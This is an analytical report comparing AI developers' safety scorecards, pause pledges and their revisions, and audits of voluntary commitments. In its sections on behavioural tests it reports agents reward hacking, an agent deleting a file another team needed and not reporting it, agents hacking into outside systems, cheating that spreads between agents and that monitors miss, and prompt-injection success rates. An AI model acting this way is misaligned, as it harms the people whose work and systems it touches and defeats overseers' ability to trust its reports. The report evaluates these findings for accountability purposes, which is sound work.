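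A few indicators measure whether a company agrees with a policy as much as how careful it is. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A developer could test its models thoroughly and still reject that policy.

The index also goes out of date quickly. Its evidence cutoff came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the attack didn't affect OpenAI's grade. Anthropic's agents have also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments, according to *AISN #79*, a newsletter by Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026).

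The index covers only developers, so readers can't use it to compare the labs with METR or a university. The institute couldn't easily extend it to them, because a university group that has never released a model has no system prompt to publish and no customers to protect. It would make no sense to mark the group down for either.

### SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, has a much narrower scorecard, which grades companies' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete treatment and 100% for an exemplary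 one. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

| Framework | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
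| Median of the twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

G42 is an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. The bottom row describes a hypothetical framework that copies the highest-scoring company's approach to each criterion. If one company scored 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 50%, their averages would be 37.5% and 25%. A company that copied the better approach to each would average 62.5%. Copying the best approach to each of the 65 criteria gives a score of 54%, three times the median.

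This comparison is more useful than the distance from 100%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their full standard is aspirational, and a company could fairly reply that frontier AI hasn't had decades to develop safety habits like aviation's. That excuse is weaker for a practice that a competitor has already put in writing. For example, Anthropic scores 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scores 0%. But copying competitors doesn't help where none of them has a good answer. No framework scored above 10% for committing the company to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

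Anthropic's first place is also less secure here than in the Safety Index. Without the governance scores, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic about 29%, while G42 falls from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so there is some reason to treat its score with caution.

SaferAI scores Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind because Meta describes possible threats in more detail and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind uses more wording that leaves its options open. The Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, with AI Lab Watch giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. These two scorecards also give credit for research and model documentation, so their results don't really conflict with SaferAI's. SaferAI's figures are better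 for judging what a company has committed to do, while the other two are more informative about what it has already done.

These scorecards aren't fully independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of papers to help grade existential safety. When all three favour the same lab, their agreement is therefore less reassuring than if each had collected its own evidence.

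The scorecards also cover different dates. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The index's panel criticised the replacement for weakening a pledge to pause. AI Lab Watch is current only to September 2025.

A framework can get a high mark from SaferAI and still not work. Companies get credit for having a threshold, even one set so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it, and for making promises, whether or not they keep them.

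### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Smaller developers scored higher than the leading labs on disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover topics such as training data, model design and how people use the models. IBM came first with 95, against a mean of 41. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, according to Aigazine. Among the six companies assessed in every edition, AI21 Labs, another small developer, scored highest, Anthropic came second, and OpenAI and Meta took the last two places.

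This is a reversal from 2023, when Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second of the same six companies. Stanford University (2025) attributes the changes to real differences in practice, such as Meta's failure to publish a technical report for its Llama 4 model. But the researchers also rewrote the indicators and made several stricter, so OpenAI's 14-point fall since 2024 reflects changes in both the company and the test. Comparing companies within the same edition avoids this problem.

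IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are the safest, because many of the indicators cover topics such as copyright, licences and personal information in training data. These are important to customers and regulators but have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on how they build their models. Business customers probably ask about this more than people who use a chatbot at home do.

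A leading lab may also have more to lose by disclosing. Google and OpenAI scored nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. These details could help competitors catch up, whereas IBM has less to fear from someone copying its model, which is well behind the frontier. This risk doesn't justify all of the secrecy, because a lab can disclose some things, such as how many people use its product for medical advice, without revealing how it trained the model.

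Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models.

Companies have also become less willing to take part, with only 30% of those Stanford contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic was among those that didn't, so the researchers compiled its report from public information. They may have missed disclosures that the company would have pointed out, though they used an AI agent to look for anything they had overlooked. The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all of which the companies have since replaced.

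### Gray Swan's tests of behaviour

All of these scorecards depend heavily on documents, but the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests the models themselves. It has 17 benchmarks. The one that attracted the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

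*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
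| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one model cheats less than another. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. Gray Swan reports a margin of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, probably a 95% range or something similar, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or Neon's. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for such a margin to explain.

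Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it tests. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's models came first, but nothing suggests that these ties affected the result. An Nvidia model did worst on another Gray Swan test even though the two companies are working together on new benchmarks. Still, a second evaluator should confirm OpenAI's lead before anyone relies on it, particularly because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them.

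A cheating rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as cheating and how well it detects it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts actions that break an explicit rule or go outside the scope of the task. It uses a language model to read records of each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. The American standards agency NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model. Comparing two models on the same test is therefore much more reliable than comparing one evaluator's 5% with another's 10%. Even on the same test, a model that hides its cheating well could look better than one that cheats openly.

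Cheating rates measured on single agents may not hold for teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that cheats 1% of the time on its own could still be a poor choice for a company that runs hundreds of copies together.

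The ranking also depends on which behaviour is tested. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. These attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3% of the time) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Claude models were close behind. Google would therefore look worse in a headline about cheating alone than it does across the full set of tests.

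### When documents and behaviour disagree

For most of the companies that appear in all three, the Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and Gray Swan's cheating test give a similar picture.

| Company | Safety Index | SaferAI | Lowest cheating rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 8.0% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 50.9% |

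Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher depends on the measure, but the three leading labs rank above xAI on every one. The rankings vary more for other developers. The Safety Index gives Meta a C- for its safety framework, and gives Alibaba and Z.ai a D- because they haven't published one. For current harms, where grades depend much more on benchmark results and actual incidents, Alibaba and Z.ai get a C- and Meta gets a D-.

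If a company has good documents but its model behaves badly in tests, the assessor should check whether the documents cover that behaviour. An agent that deletes a colleague's file hasn't crossed a typical framework's thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the company may still be following its framework. But if the company promised to prevent the behaviour, the test result should count for more than the promise, because either the company didn't do what it said or its measures didn't work.

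The opposite case, a well-behaved model from a company with poor documents, is harder to judge. The company may train its models carefully but publish little about it, in which case it deserves credit for the result. Or the model may be too weak to do much harm, and its good score may disappear when the company releases a stronger one. Without a published policy, outsiders have little idea what the company would do then.

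Which evidence matters more depends on the decision. A business choosing an agent to manage its files should rely mainly on tests of the exact model it plans to use, preferably in a similar setting. A regulator worried about models that don't exist yet can't test them, so it has to give more weight to frameworks, governance and whether the company has kept its past commitments. Averaging the two kinds of evidence would serve neither the business nor the regulator well.

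### When one company's models differ

Google DeepMind's models differ from each other more than the leading labs' best models do. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a gap of about 55 percentage points, while Neon and OpenAI's best model are about 7 points apart. A ranking of companies could put Google DeepMind third or last depending on which model it used.

Part of the difference may be due to progress over time. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation than Neon, and Anthropic's rate similarly fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. OpenAI also seems to have improved. METR found an unusually high cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the later GPT-6.2 Sol is among the best on Gray Swan's test. Because these are different tests, they can't show how much OpenAI improved.

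Progress doesn't explain differences between models of the same generation. Gray Swan's reports on Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are dated six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. OpenAI's Astra and Sol differ by only 0.3 points. This could mean OpenAI applies its safety training more evenly, but two pairs of models are too few to establish that.

The best average for judging the effect on users would weight each model by how much people use it. Suppose customers gave 90% of their agent tasks to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 10% to Neon. The weighted cheating rate would be (0.9 × 62.8%) + (0.1 × 8.0%), or about 57%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 13%. Outsiders don't know the real proportions, so they should report each model's rate separately. Neon's result is good evidence that Google DeepMind can build an agent that rarely cheats, but customers using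 Flash don't benefit from that.

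## What leading labs promised about resources and about stopping

Promises to give up computing power or stop training a model are expensive to keep. Keeping one is therefore good evidence of a company's priorities, but the expense also gives the company a reason to back out later. Scorecards such as SaferAI's give credit for these promises when a company makes them, so an assessor has to check separately whether the company kept them.

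### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote to the problem a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It hoped to solve the main technical difficulties in that time, meaning by July 2027.

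The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Any chips the company bought later didn't count. It was also ambiguous. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured enough chips in 2023 to supply 100 units of computing a year, the team would have received:

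| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If OpenAI's capacity then grew tenfold by the fourth year, the team would get only 2% of that year's total, even on the most generous reading.

All of Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team never got close to 20%. Its computing power came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for more. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike supported the main point under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

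OpenAI has a possible defence. It pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said at the time that it expected many teams to contribute, so computing power that other teams used for alignment could count towards the 20%. The sources also gave no figure for what the Superalignment team received, so the team may have got 5% in its only year. But if OpenAI was keeping its promise, it could have said so and published the numbers. On the available evidence, it probably didn't keep the promise.

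### The closed safety teams

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever had just left, and Leike resigned two days later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining team members to other parts of the company.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work" as its models improved. They described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. That is a reasonable way to do safety research, but it doesn't explain why the team couldn't get the computing power OpenAI had promised. In February 2026 OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment.

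Closing a team doesn't always end its work. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he resigned from OpenAI, to work on much the same problems. So the field as a whole lost less than OpenAI did. By 2026 OpenAI also had a project on automating alignment research, which had been Superalignment's original goal. When a lab closes a safety team, an assessor needs to know where its members went and whether anyone still works on the same problems. The closure is mostly a reorganisation if 20 of 25 people carry on under another manager, but if they all move to product work, the lab has cut its safety research, even if its total headcount stays the same.

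### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Anthropic (2023) made this commitment in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, which set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level matched a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required.

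The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips, and also every three months. If a test suggested that the model was near the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. What happened next depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could design a new one, update the policy and carry on.
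- If the model really was close to the next level, training would wait until the security measures for that level were in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only reason it gave for substantially loosening the rules was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

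In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

### How the promise changed

Anthropic restated the promise in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it also broadened the exception in that version, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. Under the exception, which appears in a footnote in version 2.1 of the policy (March 2025), Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world.

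| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready | Main exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Use interim safeguards or, if those failed, restrict the model and pause training | Might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
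| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay highly capable models in two situations | Must have a clear lead, or strong evidence that all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, and "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | The same for the firm promises |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. This leaves a large gap, because neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it worries about most. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could automate or dramatically speed up the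 work of top research teams.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't follow. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting model weights against theft by governments is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

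Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. It also added a public list of safety goals and promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them.

### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

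Competition was the main reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

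In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons. Its tests were much less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic supported, also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

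Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need were probably more than any single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

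Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy rewarded the company for not noticing danger. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a pause that hurts the company, staff have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. This is a good objection to letting a company enforce its own rule, but a weaker one to the rule itself, since an outside evaluator could decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

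### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments when it revised the policy. On a strict reading it didn't, because the policy had always allowed revisions with the board's approval, and Anthropic made this one before reaching the levels it thought it couldn't handle alone.

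Critics also say the promise was never as firm as it sounded. While the old policy was still in force, a contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* called Anthropic's presentation of it misleading, because the policy didn't strictly require a pause. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they think the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Their criticism seems fair, since Anthropic had told a government that the promise to pause was the most notable part of its policy, and people could reasonably take that as a commitment.

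How much protection the pledge offered matters more to an assessor than whether to call this a broken promise. The protection was weak from the beginning because the company could rewrite the pledge whenever its board agreed. Any other lab's voluntary pledge to stop has the same weakness.

### Learning or lowering the bar

Safety frameworks should change as companies learn more, and a policy written for the chatbots of 2023 would be a poor guide to the agents of 2026. But a company can also call it learning when it relaxes a rule that has become inconvenient. Four questions help to tell these apart:

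1. Was the old rule about to cost the company something?
2. Does the new rule demand less in the same circumstances?
3. Did the company learn something that it couldn't reasonably have known when it made the promise?
4. Did it replace the old rule with something outsiders can check?

A company's revision of a promise looks like learning if the company can point to new evidence and the change would have made sense even when the rule was far from restricting it. The revision looks like a lowering of standards if the old rule was about to restrict the company, the new rule is easier to meet, and the reason for the change was already obvious when the company made the promise.

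Anthropic's changelog, which the company includes in the policy, makes it possible to try this on real revisions:

| Revision | About to bind? | Demands less? | New knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: tests at least every six months instead of three | Yes, the latest tests were three days late | Yes | Some, as the deadline had led to rushed tests |
| March 2025: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Yes, ASL-3 safeguards took effect two months later | Yes | Some, as dangerous abilities didn't fit neatly into levels |
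| May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Yes, it took effect that month | Slightly | Little, mostly a judgement about which threats matter |
| February 2026: pause pledge dropped | Probably within a few years | Yes | Some |
| April 2026: trustees may request outside review of risk reports | No | No, it demands more | Not needed |

Most of the changes that loosened the policy came shortly before or after a rule began to apply. The timing is suspicious but not conclusive, because a company also learns most about a rule when it first has to follow it. For example, Anthropic (2026) says in its revision notes that when the tests were three days late, the extra time improved their quality. The company deserves some credit for reporting a lapse that outsiders would probably never have found.

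The change to the threshold for AI that does AI research is more worrying. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model would have crossed this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would cross if it could fit two years of AI progress into one.

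Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July. Under the new version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch AI progress speeding itself up, and a steady pace might stay steady. That makes sense, but METR thought it plausible that the company's models as of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold for this risk. That timing matters a great deal in judging the revisions. In its favour, Anthropic had already done some of what the old threshold would have required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

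Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge are mixed. It could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests would be, but it certainly knew about competition, since the first version of the pledge had an exception for a reckless rival. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change the thresholds, but a less convincing reason to stop promising to pause once a danger is clear. On balance, the change looks more like a weakening of the commitment than a response to what Anthropic had learned, although the company was unusually open about it.

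Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it wouldn't keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also point out that a real pause, which the change gave up, would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and still justifies a release wouldn't have the same effect.

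### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as they approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. Their views may have affected how harshly they described the changes, but anyone can check whether a company changed its wording.

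The texts clearly support the verdict on Anthropic. OpenAI's change was smaller and weakened its promise without removing it. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is close to the exception Anthropic had from October 2024 until it rewrote its policy.

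Google DeepMind's original commitment was weaker, as it never flatly promised to stop. In its first framework, from May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put the work on hold or take other precautions. In its February 2025 revision, it said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The institute recommends in its report that the company "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

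The case against Meta is the least certain. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. The institute's main recommendations to Meta concern whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits, and don't mention pauses. An assessor should compare Meta's old and new wording before repeating the charge.

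Even a firm promise to stop is also worth little if only the people who would lose most from keeping it can decide whether it applies. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

### Releases that companies held back

Labs have also limited releases when no published rule required it. In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

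Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, in June, after about two months without general sales of a model of this class. The restriction is probably the best example of a leading lab accepting a real cost for safety. It may also have been good publicity, but few companies would advertise a product by refusing to sell it to most of their customers.

Anthropic's safety framework had little to do with its decision to restrict Mythos in April. The framework had never made cyberattacks a formal category, and Anthropic had removed the references to them in February. Anthropic therefore deserves credit for its judgement, but the framework's list of catastrophic risks had left out the danger that led to the restriction.

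Restrictions that a government imposes don't count in a lab's favour, because obeying an order isn't a voluntary sacrifice. Within days of Fable 5's release, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

Anthropic also lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute's reviewers still criticised the company's other military work, so the refusal is evidence that Anthropic kept to particular limits, not that it avoided military harm.

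### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

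News reports differ about what Anthropic stopped. Ortutay describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company could do both, but one that pauses only releases can still train more powerful models and use them internally, where some of the most serious risks arise.

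A six-week delay is short, and Anthropic could easily afford it. The company had raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news of the delay, so investors evidently didn't expect a serious loss. A safety measure that costs little can still be useful. A better test will be whether Anthropic shows what it improved during the six weeks, and whether it waits longer if the work isn't finished.

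Employees may deserve some of the credit. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed a petition for "pacing the frontier". Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed had endorsed his concerns. It is hard to know whether Amodei would have acted without this pressure.

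The delay also didn't set a new rule. Anthropic's policy hadn't required it, and version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page two days later. The company will be free to decide differently the next time safety work falls behind.

### Support for a pause that others join

In 2026 the leading labs became more willing to talk about stopping together. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute examined their conditions and found that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals didn't define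 what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

Labs have a sensible reason to set such conditions. If one lab stops and four equally capable competitors don't, the world may get dangerous AI nearly as soon, built by less careful people. But if every lab waits for the others, none ever has to act, and the endorsement requires no sacrifice. It would be worth more if a lab also named the test result that should trigger a pause, funded research on how to verify a pause, or agreed in advance to let an outside body decide.

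In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which Ortutay quotes him as calling "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to slow development instead, through laws that would require outside testing and block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety had kept up.

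Such a law would do much of what Anthropic promised to do alone in 2023, and it would also bind competitors, which would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise. Supporting a specific bill is a more serious commitment than endorsing a worldwide pause, because a legislature might pass the bill and the law might stop the lab's own next model. An assessor can check which bills each company has backed, opposed or tried to weaken. Curi reports that OpenAI supported an independent auditing bill in California at the last minute, after its researchers pushed the company to stop resisting regulation.

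## Checking which promises on testing and disclosure were kept

Labs have promised to test their models and publish the results far more often than they have promised to stop building them. Promises to test and publish are easier to keep, and many have a deadline or apply to every new model, so an assessor can check them fairly soon.

### How to audit a promise

1. Copy the exact wording, along with the date, the signatories and the models it covers. News summaries usually leave out the conditions.
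2. Turn the promise into an act that a company either did or didn't do by a certain date. Nobody can check "protect children", but anyone can check "publish child-safety test results with every new model".
3. Decide what evidence would count before looking for any. It is otherwise easy to accept a blog post from a company one likes and demand an audit from a company one doesn't.
4. Score the promise as kept, kept late, broken or, if the company has published nothing either way, unknown.
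5. Send the result to the company and print its reply next to the score.

Sometimes outsiders can't judge whether a company has followed a framework because its text is confidential. In September 2026, ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, published a coalition letter asking the White House to release its confidential voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models.

### The White House commitments of 2023

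Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not xAI. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward people who report weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

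Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement.

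The last column below leaves out the commitment on society's greatest challenges because its three indicators have little to do with preventing harm from AI. They cover research on problems such as climate change and cancer, training for students and workers, and public understanding of AI.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score | Score without "greatest challenges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 85% |
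| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 89% |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 78% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 74% |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% | 70% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | 67% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% | 15% |
| Average of all 16 | 16 | 53% | 55% |

OpenAI leads on the published score, but Anthropic leads when the assessor counts only safety-related commitments. The gap between the three leading labs and the average signatory is much larger than the gaps among the three. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these labs did more than other signatories than it is for any ranking among them.

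Many companies had no models that produce images or sound, so they automatically met all four indicators on labelling such content. Such a company could have published nothing and still scored 13%, the same as Apple, which does make such models and earned its four points on other indicators.

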